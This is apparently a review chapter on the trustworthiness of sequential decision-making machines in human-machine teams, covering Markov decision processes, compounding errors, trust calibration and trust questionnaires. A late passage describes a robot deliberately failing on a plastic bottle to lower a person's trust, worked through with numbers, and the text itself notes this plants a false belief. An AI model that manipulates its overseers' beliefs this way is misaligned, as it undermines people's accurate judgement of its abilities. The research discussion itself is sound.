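# Trustworthiness of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Human-Machine Teams: Robustness, Interpretability and Autonomy

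## Machines that decide in sequence and the people who work with them

A sequential decision-making system is a machine that chooses one action after another, where each action changes the situation in which it makes the next choice. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and software agents built on language models, which click through websites or edit code on someone's behalf. People usually assign the work, watch some of it, step in when it goes wrong and depend on the result. A machine is trustworthy if its properties justify that dependence, whereas trust is a person's attitude and can be misplaced. Three properties recur in research on trustworthiness: robustness, which means that the machine still performs well when conditions change; interpretability, which means that people can understand and predict what it does; and a well-chosen level of autonomy,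 which is how far it may act without a person.

### Why a sequence is harder than a single prediction

A program that sorts X-ray images gets a new image whether or not it labelled the last one correctly, so its errors add up, but one error does not cause another.

*One-Off Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial-intelligence textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that chooses once between a short route with a 20% chance of an accident and a long route with a 1% chance. It also chooses whether to wear protective pads. Each combination of choice and outcome gets a score between 0 and 100. Weighting the scores by the probability of each outcome gives 83 for the short route with pads, the highest of the four options. A real robot has to keep choosing as it drives, and its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

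*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how errors compound in imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. If the machine errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert met, and those errors do not affect later situations, a run of $T$ steps will contain about $T\epsilon$ errors. But a wrong turn can put a car somewhere the expert never drove, where the training data offer no guidance, and more errors follow. The expected number of mistakes can then reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, that means an average of up to 25 mistakes per run, compared with 0.5 if errors did not affect later situations.

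Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the partly trained machine act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the machine reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. The extra cost grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$, the length of the run. When nobody could recover, $u$ may grow with $T$, in which case the guarantee is no better than before. The error rate of a sequential machine is therefore of little use without knowing whether anyone can recover from the errors.

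*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the length of task a machine can complete depends on its accuracy at each step. If the machine gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The longest task it can finish half the time is then about $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps, or 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a test of single questions, therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

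Treating each step's errors as independent of earlier ones is a strong assumption, which Sinha and colleagues tested on language models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best performer in that experiment, Qwen3-32B without written-out reasoning, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate later answers became. Larger models showed the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

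Late feedback also makes it hard to identify bad decisions. A chess program receives its result only at the end of the game, and a loss doesn't show which move caused it. A person who supervises such a machine has the same problem, since a bad decision can look sensible for a long time.

### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

In a simple example, a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer while a dispatcher at the depot oversees it. On the way, the robot comes to a road. Crossing takes 2 minutes, but the robot has a 5% chance of getting stuck, which adds 60 minutes until someone frees it. A detour over a footbridge takes 6 minutes and always works. The numbers are invented to show how the standard mathematics works.

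That mathematics is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an MDP as having a set of states (the situations the machine can be in), a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$, a number for how good or bad that step was. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the designer has to define states that capture whatever matters from the past. For example, if yesterday's charging affects how far the robot can drive today, the state should include the battery level.

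A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the machine picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward that follows from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. For a short trip with a definite end, $\gamma$ can simply be 1. Since chance affects what happens, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, and the expected return from a state is that state's value. The best achievable value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

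$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

In words: a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the average worth of wherever that action leads.

The robot's reward is minus the number of minutes it takes. Crossing has an expected reward of $-2 + 0.05 \times (-60) = -5$ and the detour has a reward of $-6$, so the optimal policy crosses. It would switch to the detour if the chance of getting stuck rose above 4 in 60, about 6.7%, where the two routes have the same expected reward.

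If the robot makes the trip twenty times, the chance that it never gets stuck is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Crossing every time takes 100 minutes on average and the detour takes 120, so the policy still looks right. Crossing is faster in about 74% of such runs (those with at most one failure) and slower in the remaining 26%, sometimes by hours. These figures treat the crossings as independent. If icy days cause the failures, the failures cluster, and runs with no failures and runs with many both become more likely for the same overall 5% failure rate.

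The calculation assumed that every minute matters equally, and whether this policy suits the dispatcher depends on that assumption. A customer waiting for medicine may prefer the slow, certain route. The designer can express that preference by making the penalty for getting stuck larger than the minutes lost. Israelsen and colleagues do something similar for a delivery truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. Their truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 for being caught, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. They acknowledge that these values are arbitrary, and changing them makes the truck take more or less risk.

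A plain MDP is adequate for the truck only if roadside sensors reveal the gang's position at every step, so that the truck's state is always known. If the sensors are patchy, the truck has to work with probabilities about where the gang might be. Researchers call this partial observability, and the extended model a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Most real settings are partially observable; the delivery robot, for example, cannot see the car behind the parked van.

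### Where policies come from

When there are few states and all the probabilities are known, an algorithm such as value iteration can solve the Bellman equation by repeatedly updating every state until the values settle. This takes too long for large problems, so machines rely on approximations, for instance by sampling possible futures from the present state only. A machine may therefore act on an inexact solution even when its description of the world is perfect.

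Reinforcement learning applies when nobody can supply the probabilities. The machine tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it as a framework for decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences and limited information. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds the policy or the value estimates, which lets the method handle camera images and other inputs too varied for a table. The policy then consists of a great many numerical weights and contains no readable rule such as "cross if the road is dry".

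In symbolic planning, a person describes the world in statements that are either true or false, and describes each action by what must be true before it and what changes after it. For example, crossing the road requires that the robot is at the kerb, and makes it true that the robot is on the far side. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current facts to the goal. People can read the resulting plan line by line. However, classical planning cannot represent a 5% chance that an action fails, and someone has to write the descriptions correctly.

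The two traditions share the idea of a subtask. People plan on several time scales at once. A traveller decides to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, and carries out each decision through muscle movements. An ordinary MDP has only single-step actions. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added multi-step actions, called options, and kept the rest of the mathematics intact. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may begin, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option can begin only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open.

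A machine can choose among subtasks just as it chooses among single actions, and it can also examine the steps within them. Sutton and colleagues showed that a machine can do better than planned by interrupting a subtask when a better choice appears. For the robot, "cross the road" is a natural subtask that begins at a kerb, has its own steering policy, and ends on the far side or in a rut. A dispatcher would also give instructions or ask questions at this level, rather than at the level of wheel angles.

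### Language models join the class

Until recently, a language model looked more like the X-ray program. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe the older method of tuning these models on human preferences as a degenerate MDP with a single step. The prompt is the only state, the whole response is the only action, and the episode ends after one score. An agent built on a language model operates in a POMDP with many steps. Its actions include text, tool calls and commands that alter its surroundings, and rewards may come for partial progress or only on completion.

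*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a concrete case, a simulated online shop called WebShop. The observation is the current web page together with the shopping instruction, and the action is a short text command to search or click. The shop returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Because no single page contains all the relevant information, the model acts on the full record of pages and commands so far. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses the same formulation for web tasks and for navigating a partly visible space. The record matters because past mistakes in it make new ones more likely for some models, as the running-total experiment showed.

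In this formal sense, the shopping agent and the delivery robot are the same kind of machine, and clicking "buy now" can be about as hard to undo as driving a wheel into a rut. They differ in many other ways. For example, the robot's designer can list its actions on one page, whereas a language model can write almost anything.

### When a person and a machine form a team

Machines can depend on people who are not their teammates. The University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver* describes a study of delivery robots on real streets by Stuart Reeves, Hannah Pelikan and Marina Cantarutti. Passers-by stepped aside or slowed down to stay behind a robot. A window cleaner paused work to let one through, and nudged it with a foot when it slowed. The robots needed this help to make their deliveries, although the people helping had no stake in them.

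A common purpose was missing. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the psychologist Eduardo Salas's account of a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. It also adopts the distinction between task-work, which each member does alone, and team-work, which coordinates their efforts. A tool does only task-work. A spelling checker, for example, keeps underlining words in the same way whether or not the writer agrees.

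Researchers disagree about how much more than this "team" should mean. Lou and colleagues see today's AI agents as active collaborators that plan, reflect and take initiative, although they grant that a machine cannot carry full responsibility for a decision. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) order the terms by closeness. Interaction needs only an interface, collaboration adds shared goals, and teaming is a closer partnership still, though the boundaries are soft. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, are more sceptical of these terms. They ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI, and how anyone would use the standard definitions to tell a teammate from a tool. They sorted 53 experimental papers by team structure and found five distinct types of human-AI team. Research on such teams includes a person and a face-recognition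 system that check who may enter a building, as well as two people and an AI that fly a reconnaissance mission together, and a finding about the first need not hold for the second.

A human-machine team can be defined as at least one person and one machine whose actions depend on each other and serve a shared goal. The machine does not have to want anything. The goal is shared if the machine's reward favours the outcomes the person is after. An observer can also check dependence, for which Hughes and Habli borrow four grades from the psychology of teams. Work is pooled if the robot and a human courier each deliver their own parcels and the depot counts the total. It is sequential if the robot waits for the dispatcher's approval before it sets off. It is reciprocal if the two go back and forth, with the robot reporting a blocked kerb and the dispatcher suggesting another. In the intensive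 grade, everyone works on the problem as a unit. The street robots and their window cleaner are not a team because they do not share a goal, while the dispatcher and the delivery robot meet both conditions, since the robot needs someone to free it and the dispatcher needs the parcels to arrive.

The dispatcher therefore has good reason to ask whether the robot will still work when conditions change, whether its behavior can be understood, and how much it should do alone. Crossing is the better choice at a 5% risk, but if ice doubles that risk, the average crossing takes 8 minutes and the same policy is wrong. A robot that turns away from an empty road may have detected ice or may have a dirty camera, and the dispatcher can't tell which from the depot. The robot could pick its own route every time, ask before each crossing, or ask only when the choice is close.

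## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness, and how a person's trust is measured

Researchers distinguish reliance, which is what a person does with a machine, from trust, which is the person's attitude to it, and both from trustworthiness, which depends on what the machine can actually do. For example, a dispatcher who lets a delivery robot choose its own route is relying on it, whether or not they trust it. They may have checked its record, or they may be too busy watching three other robots to step in, and an onlooker couldn't tell which.

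### An attitude, a behaviour and a property

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine, or another person, will help them reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is not involved if the outcome is certain or the person has nothing to lose. Following a model from social psychology, the review holds that beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

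Reliance is the behaviour that trust can lead to, such as delegating to the machine, following its advice or letting it act without intervening. Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a machine they trust. A dispatcher who trusts a robot may still steer it by hand over a crossing because switching it to automatic would take longer than driving it across. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice, so two people who trust a machine equally can rely on it to very different degrees.

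Reliability belongs to the machine. It is how consistently the machine succeeds at a stated task when it repeats that task under the same conditions. Trustworthiness belongs to the machine too, but it covers everything that would justify relying on it for a given task and partner, so it also depends on what a failure costs and what the alternative is. Suppose the dispatcher can steer the robot across the road by remote control. This takes $c$ minutes and succeeds with probability $q$, while the robot alone succeeds with probability $p$, and a failure costs $L$ minutes either way. Letting the robot go is the better choice when

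$$(1-p)L < c + (1-q)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > q - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a failure loses 60 minutes, steering takes 6, and the dispatcher succeeds 99% of the time, the threshold for letting the robot cross alone is 89%. The robot succeeds 95% of the time, so it should cross alone even though the dispatcher is the better driver. If the parcel contains medicine and a failure is as bad as losing 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 98% and the dispatcher should steer. The robot is equally reliable in both cases, but it is trustworthy enough to cross alone only with the ordinary parcel.

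People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They call this misuse, which means relying on a machine beyond its capabilities. Their example of disuse, or relying too little, is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, apply both terms to autonomous machines, along with a third, abuse. Abuse means deploying a machine where it does not belong, and the person who works beside it may have had no say in that decision.

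### What trust rests on

In an influential account of where trust between people in organisations comes from, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguish trust from prediction. Employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, and this makes them unwilling to bring any. Similarly, being able to predict what a machine will do is not enough reason to rely on it.

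On their account, trust depends on how the trusting person perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and on how inclined that person is to trust others in general. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Any of these can be missing while the others are present. For example, a skilled and honest mentor may have no attachment to a junior colleague. The colleague would then be unwise to confess a mistake, since the mentor might use the information for the company's benefit.

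For machines, Lee and See translate ability, integrity and benevolence into performance, process and purpose, respectively. Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done it, for example the share of crossings the robot has completed. Process is how it works, including whether its way of choosing routes suits the roads in question. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

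The last of these is the loosest match. A mentor has goodwill of their own, but a robot's purpose is what its designers intended, and the dispatcher knows it only if somebody has explained it. If the robot learned its policy from rewards, the reward that the designers wrote down may also not capture what they wanted.

Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. A dispatcher who has seen only successful crossings has little other basis for trusting the robot when a crossing fails. A dispatcher who also knows that the wheels slip on ice can attribute the failure to the weather and go on trusting the robot on dry days.

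### Trust as the expectation that a contract will hold

Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that discussing trust in a machine makes little sense without stating what the person trusts it to do. They call this the contract, which may be explicit or implicit and might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment. A machine is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the machine if they perceive it as able to keep the contract and accept vulnerability to its actions.

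Their example is a program that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance. Nobody should trust it to be right in general. But if an explanation of how it works shows which kinds of case it does well on and which it does badly on, a user can rely on it for the first kind, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%.

On this account, trust is warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose someone trusts a program because it has a polished screen. Well-funded projects tend to produce both polished screens and accurate programs, but this person would trust the program just as much if it became less accurate behind the same screen. That trust is unwarranted, even if the program happens to be excellent. Jacovi and Miller turn this into an experiment that measures trust before and after handicapping or improving the machine's real ability. The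 size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Warranted trust can come from two kinds of evidence. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands how the machine makes decisions and finds that this matches their own view of how such decisions should be made. Extrinsic trust comes from observing results, and is warranted only to the extent that the test cases resemble the cases the person will meet. This resemblance is hard to ensure for a sequential machine, because its own choices and the dispatcher's interventions determine which situations it meets. A record of crossings made under a vigilant dispatcher may be a poor guide to how the robot would perform under one who rarely looks.

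### Two parties that adapt to each other

These accounts mostly describe a person assessing a machine. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, write that increasingly capable and interactive AI has challenged the older picture of a human supervising a high-performing machine in a well-defined task. Chiou had already proposed a relational alternative in 2021 with John Lee, coauthor of Lee and See. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on research needs, adopts much of it. In this account, trust develops over repeated exchanges in which each side's choices affect what the other gets. The quality to look for in a machine is responsivity, or how effectively it adapts to the person and the situation.

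Much of the difference lies in goals. The committee warns against assuming that team members have the same goals, particularly when conditions change quickly. People may also distrust a machine that performs well when it acts on information they don't have. For example, a dispatcher who hasn't heard about a burst water main may distrust a robot that leaves the shortest route to avoid it.

The committee also cites studies in which calibrating people's trust did not improve performance. Chiou and Lee's explanation is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine succeed and fail on the same cases. If the robot and the dispatcher both do badly on icy mornings and well otherwise, knowing when the robot will fail doesn't help, because the dispatcher would fail too. Calibration helps when the two have different weaknesses. By the same reasoning, relying on a machine that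 performs worse than a person can be right if it frees the person for something more important, which $c$ accounts for in the threshold above.

Johnson and Bradshaw, whom the committee cites, add that teammates need to be able to influence one another, which they call directability. If the dispatcher can redirect the robot halfway across, a mistaken decision to rely on it does less harm. How much this influence matters depends on how much the two need each other. Verhagen's *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration* distinguishes complete independence, complementary independence, optional interdependence and required interdependence. In required interdependence, neither member can competently carry out the action alone, but they can do it together. A dispatcher's decision to use the robot therefore suggests trust if the dispatcher could have done the job without it, but not if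 there was no other way to deliver the parcel.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. In their sense of the word, people can trust only someone who could betray them, and betrayal requires goodwill or a commitment. Annette Baier illustrates the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, a robot that gets stuck in a rut has not betrayed its users either, because it has no goodwill towards them and has made them no commitment.

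Mayer and colleagues give the objection some support, since their definition applies to a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition", but it requires only that the party be perceived this way, not that it actually have volition. Jacovi and Miller similarly reserve the term "AI" for automation to which the user attributes intent, and suggest calling the attitude to other automation reliance. On this view, two dispatchers could expect exactly the same of the same robot, and only the one who thought it had intentions would trust it.

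Lee and See's definition avoids the difficulty because it requires only an attitude about whether the machine will help. People do have such attitudes, which affect what they do and can be accurate or inaccurate, and this is consistent with the philosophical objection. The objection does have force when it comes to blame. Jacovi and Miller chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. If the robot strands a parcel of medicine, the blame falls on the people who promised that it would cope and those who sent it out.

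### Three hard cases

People may leave a reliable machine unused whether or not they distrust it. The paper-mill operators may have believed that the controllers would let them down, which is distrust. People who have never heard of a machine lack trust in it but do not distrust it, a distinction Jacovi and Miller insist on. Others may trust the machine fully but find it too much trouble to start. Demonstrating the machine's record might win over the operators, but it would not persuade people who find the machine a nuisance.

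In the opposite case, a machine fails but is persuasive, so people trust it and rely on it when it deserves neither. A polished screen is one cause. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Tone can have a similar effect. Lee and See report that software that tells people what they should "definitely" do tends to appeal to dominant users, while software that says "perhaps" appeals to submissive ones. Neither wording indicates whether the advice is right. Mayer and colleagues' model allows for this case because trust in it follows perceived ability, and perceptions can be wrong. The model does not by itself provide a way to detect the error, but the experiment of secretly handicapping the machine does.

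The hardest case is a machine that is competent only with a particular partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) includes such a machine in a study of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on limited hints from each other. One of the artificial players, Rainbow, had learned the game by playing with another program, Piers, whose rules derive from human play. Machines trained with a single partner typically play well with that partner and make more mistakes with anyone else.

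Trustworthiness should be defined relative to a partner as well as a task. For example, Rainbow may well be trustworthy with Piers but probably isn't with a person, so no single figure for its trustworthiness would be correct. A long record of good games with Piers is sound evidence that Rainbow fulfils a contract to play well with Piers, but a human player has no interest in that contract.

### Average trust and calibrated trust

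Trust is calibrated when it is high where the machine will succeed and low where it will fail. Lee and See use "calibration" for the overall match between trust and the machine's capability, and distinguish it from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If a machine's success rate ranges from 20% to 95% across tasks but a person's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, a dispatcher may trust the robot on pavements but not at kerbs, or in the morning but not after dark.

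The average level of trust leaves most of this out, as an invented example shows. Two dispatchers each oversee 100 crossings, of which the robot would complete 70 if left alone. Before each crossing, they rate their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Both give a 6 whenever they let the robot cross on its own and a 3 whenever they take over.

| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Relied, and the robot succeeded | 65 | 49 |
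| Relied, and the robot failed | 5 | 21 |
| Took over, though the robot would have succeeded | 5 | 21 |
| Took over, and the robot would have failed | 25 | 9 |
| Crossings left to the robot | 70 | 70 |
| Average trust rating | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Decisions that suited the outcome | 90 | 58 |

Neither a questionnaire averaged over the day nor a count of takeovers would show a difference between A and B. Yet A relied on the robot in 93% of the crossings it could complete and 17% of those it could not, while B relied on it in 70% of both, which is no more selective than choosing at random. B still looks well calibrated overall, because that rate matches the robot's 70% success rate.

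B would do better to trust the robot blindly and let it cross every time, which would give 70 suitable decisions instead of 58. An observer who compared B's average reliance with the robot's success rate would call this overtrust, but matching the two doesn't help a person who can't tell when the robot will succeed.

The robot is the same in both columns. In discussing what it calls justified trust, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that a user's skill at judging a machine can at best make the person's use of the machine more accurate or robust, not the machine itself.

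The count in the last row gives both kinds of error equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. A needless takeover might waste 6 minutes and a stranded robot 60. With those figures, and ignoring the chance that the dispatchers fail, A's ten errors waste 330 minutes and B's 42 errors waste 1,386. A proper evaluation would weight the cells accordingly, and it needs many decisions because a sensible choice can turn out badly in any single case.

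### Questionnaires

The questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is still one of the standard ways to measure a person's trust in a system. People rate twelve statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements are favourable (the system is dependable) and others are unfavourable (I am wary of the system). Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, so researchers commonly reverse the unfavourable ratings and combine all twelve into one score.

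There is evidence against this. The National Academies committee cites several studies in which distrust behaves as a separate, though related, attitude. It also reports that when highly reliable automation fails, people split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group, and that differences in their general readiness to trust do not explain the split well. An average of their trust ratings would fall between the two groups, where few people are.

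Later scales have several dimensions. Malle and Ullman's, for example, separates trust in a robot's reliability and capability from trust in its sincerity and ethics. The distinction would be useful for a shopping agent that is good at finding products but steers users towards the ones that earn it commission, because a single score would average the two kinds of trust.

Jacovi and Miller argue that asking people whether they trust a program on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing bad happens if the program errs. They want researchers to study trust using tasks that take people real effort and where a mistake would do harm.

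Attig and colleagues developed two scales for a related subject, the experience of working together. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how cooperative a partner seems in a single task, for instance whether it makes its intentions clear. It has 14 items; a fifteenth, about noticing differences in approach, performed poorly and was dropped. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items, three each on the sense of being a team, on one's own contribution and on the partner's. Respondents answer both on a six-point scale.

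Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, with Piers and with Rainbow. In the second, 182 people checked encyclopaedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot, which differed in how far they served the user's goal and how much they did unasked. In the third, 133 drivers rated Tesla's planner for long trips and charging stops. The drivers completed only the cooperativity scale, because Attig and colleagues judged the planner to have too little agency for anyone to experience it as a teammate.

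The Hanabi players gave human partners an average cooperativity score of 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. The average teaming scores were 4.5, 4.3 and 3.3, respectively. Attig and colleagues had predicted this order because they expected Rainbow, which had developed its own style of play, to be harder to understand and predict than Piers.

The small advantage of the human partners deserves some caution because the players learned whether they had been playing with a person or a machine after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires, which could have influenced their scores. The difference between the human partners and Piers was also not statistically significant on the teaming scale. The announcement cannot easily explain the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow, as both are machines.

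The three items about the respondent's own contribution worked badly. Players rated their own teamwork about the same with every partner, at 4.5 with a person, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow. The items' average internal consistency was 0.55, against 0.91 for the items on the team as a whole. (A value of 1 would mean that the answers to all the items moved together.) Consistency was better with the chatbot, where people had more freedom in how much effort to put in. Hanabi forces its players to cooperate, which leaves little for such items to measure.

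Cooperativity scores correlated with ratings of the machine's trustworthiness at 0.66 on average, but people gave both sets of ratings in the same sitting, which can inflate correlations. Attig and colleagues have not yet linked either scale to task performance, error rates or how often people override the machine, though they recommend doing so. A high teaming score could therefore mean that the machine is a good partner or only that it is pleasant to work with.

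### What people do

Researchers can measure trust by observing a person's behaviour instead of asking them about it. Israelsen and Ahmed list several behaviours that reflect trust: which tasks a person assigns to the machine, whether they accept its plan or order a new one, and whether they switch off its autonomy and take manual control. Researchers can also record how closely a person monitors the machine, for example by counting how often the dispatcher opens the camera feed.

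People's behaviour can differ from the trust they report. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. They conclude that designers should aim to calibrate behaviour, which is observable, instead of an attitude that nobody can measure directly.

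This is good advice for someone who wants a particular team to do well under fixed conditions, but behaviour alone is a poor guide to what will happen when conditions change. Suppose a busy dispatcher never overrides the robot. This will continue on a quiet day if the reason is trust, but not if the reason is workload. Finding out which it is requires asking the dispatcher or running an experiment that varies the workload.

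Appropriate reliance is also hard to measure from behaviour when the machine acts in sequence, because filling in the lower half of the table above requires knowing what the robot would have done if the dispatcher had not taken over. When a program gives one-off advice, the researcher knows the advice whether or not the person takes it, and can compare it with the right answer. But if a dispatcher steers the robot away from a kerb, the crossing never happens. In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment of the takeover and run the robot's own policy many times to estimate its chance of success. They can't do this on a real street, so field studies will tend to record the failures people allowed but miss the successes they prevented.

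The National Academies committee would like researchers to study cooperation as well as reliance, for example by observing whether a team member helps another when doing so is against its own interests. Psychologists call such a situation a strain test, and passing one is known to strengthen trust in a relationship. The measure suits teams whose members' goals can conflict. It wouldn't work in a game like Hanabi, where the players have identical goals by design and so never have to choose between their own interests and a teammate's.

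In emergencies there may be no time to ask people how much they trust a machine. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating trust continuously from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and adjusting the machine's explanations accordingly. The model would infer workload, stress and emotion from these signals, then infer trust from those states. The framework is conceptual and isn't backed by an experiment. The inference from stress to trust seems weak, since a firefighter's heart may be racing because of the fire rather than distrust of the machine.

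### Trust as a hidden state

A robot could also estimate a person's trust while working with them. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats trust as a hidden variable in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) learned from data. The robot infers trust from the person's behaviour, predicts how its actions will change that trust, and chooses actions to improve the team's long-term performance.

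In general form, such a robot holds a belief $b(\theta)$, the probability it assigns to each trust level $\theta$. It takes an action $a^R$, the person responds with $a^H$ (intervening or not), and the action has an outcome $e$, such as success or failure. The new belief is

$$b'(\theta') \propto \sum_{\theta} P(\theta' \mid \theta, e)\, P(a^H \mid \theta, a^R)\, b(\theta)$$

The factor $P(a^H \mid \theta, a^R)$ is how likely a person with trust $\theta$ was to respond as they did, and $P(\theta' \mid \theta, e)$ is how likely the outcome $e$ was to move their trust from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The sign $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

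Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dispatcher's trust in the delivery robot is either high or low, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 50%. When the robot rolls towards the road, a dispatcher with high trust intervenes 10% of the time and one with low trust 60%. If the dispatcher does not intervene, the probability of high trust rises to $0.45/(0.45+0.20)$, about 69%. If the robot then gets across, and a success turns low trust into high trust 30% of the time, the probability rises further, to about 78%. If it gets stuck instead, and a failure turns high trust into low trust half the time, the probability falls to about 35%.

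Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their model on a table-clearing task with 201 people in simulation and 20 people beside a real robot. The robot built up trust by clearing low-risk objects first. It also sometimes failed on purpose. They conclude that maximising trust does not always give the best team performance.

A robot can sometimes reduce the expected loss by failing deliberately. Suppose it breaks a glass 30% of the time, losing 100 points, while the person can move the glass safely at a loss of 5. If a trusting person leaves the glass to the robot 90% of the time, the expected loss is 27.5 points. With a distrustful person, who leaves it to the robot only 40% of the time, the expected loss is 15. If the robot first drops a plastic bottle, losing 2 points, and this has an even chance of making the trusting person distrustful, the expected loss falls from 27.5 to 23.25.

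A robot that could ask the person to take the glass would lose even fewer points, 5. To do this, it must recognise what it is bad at and have a way to tell the person. The trick with the bottle also depends on people's trust having low specificity, so that a failure with plastic lowers their trust in the robot with glass. The resulting change in trust is unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's test, because the robot's ability has not changed. The person becomes more usefully cautious about the glass but forms a false belief about the robot's ability with the bottle.

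## How a machine's competence is measured and how it can assess itself

A robot needs an estimate of how likely it is to drop a glass before it can decide whether to leave the task to a person. The estimate could come from the robot's designers, a record of past attempts or its own calculations. In each case, someone first has to decide what counts as doing the job well enough.

### Competence against a standard

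Expected return is an obvious measure of competence, since the machine often computes it anyway, but it doesn't show how likely the machine is to meet a deadline. For the delivery robot, crossing the road takes 5 minutes on average and the detour takes 6, but 95% of crossings take 2 minutes and the rest take 62. If the parcel has to arrive within 5 minutes, crossing is better because it meets the deadline with probability 0.95 and the detour never does. If the customer can wait 10 minutes, the detour is better because it is certain to arrive in time, while crossing still succeeds with probability 0.95.

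Israelsen and colleagues add that an expected return averages good and bad outcomes into one number, which hides the spread and the worst cases. Its scale is also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the expected return by ten without changing the machine's behaviour, so a return of 500 means little to a dispatcher.

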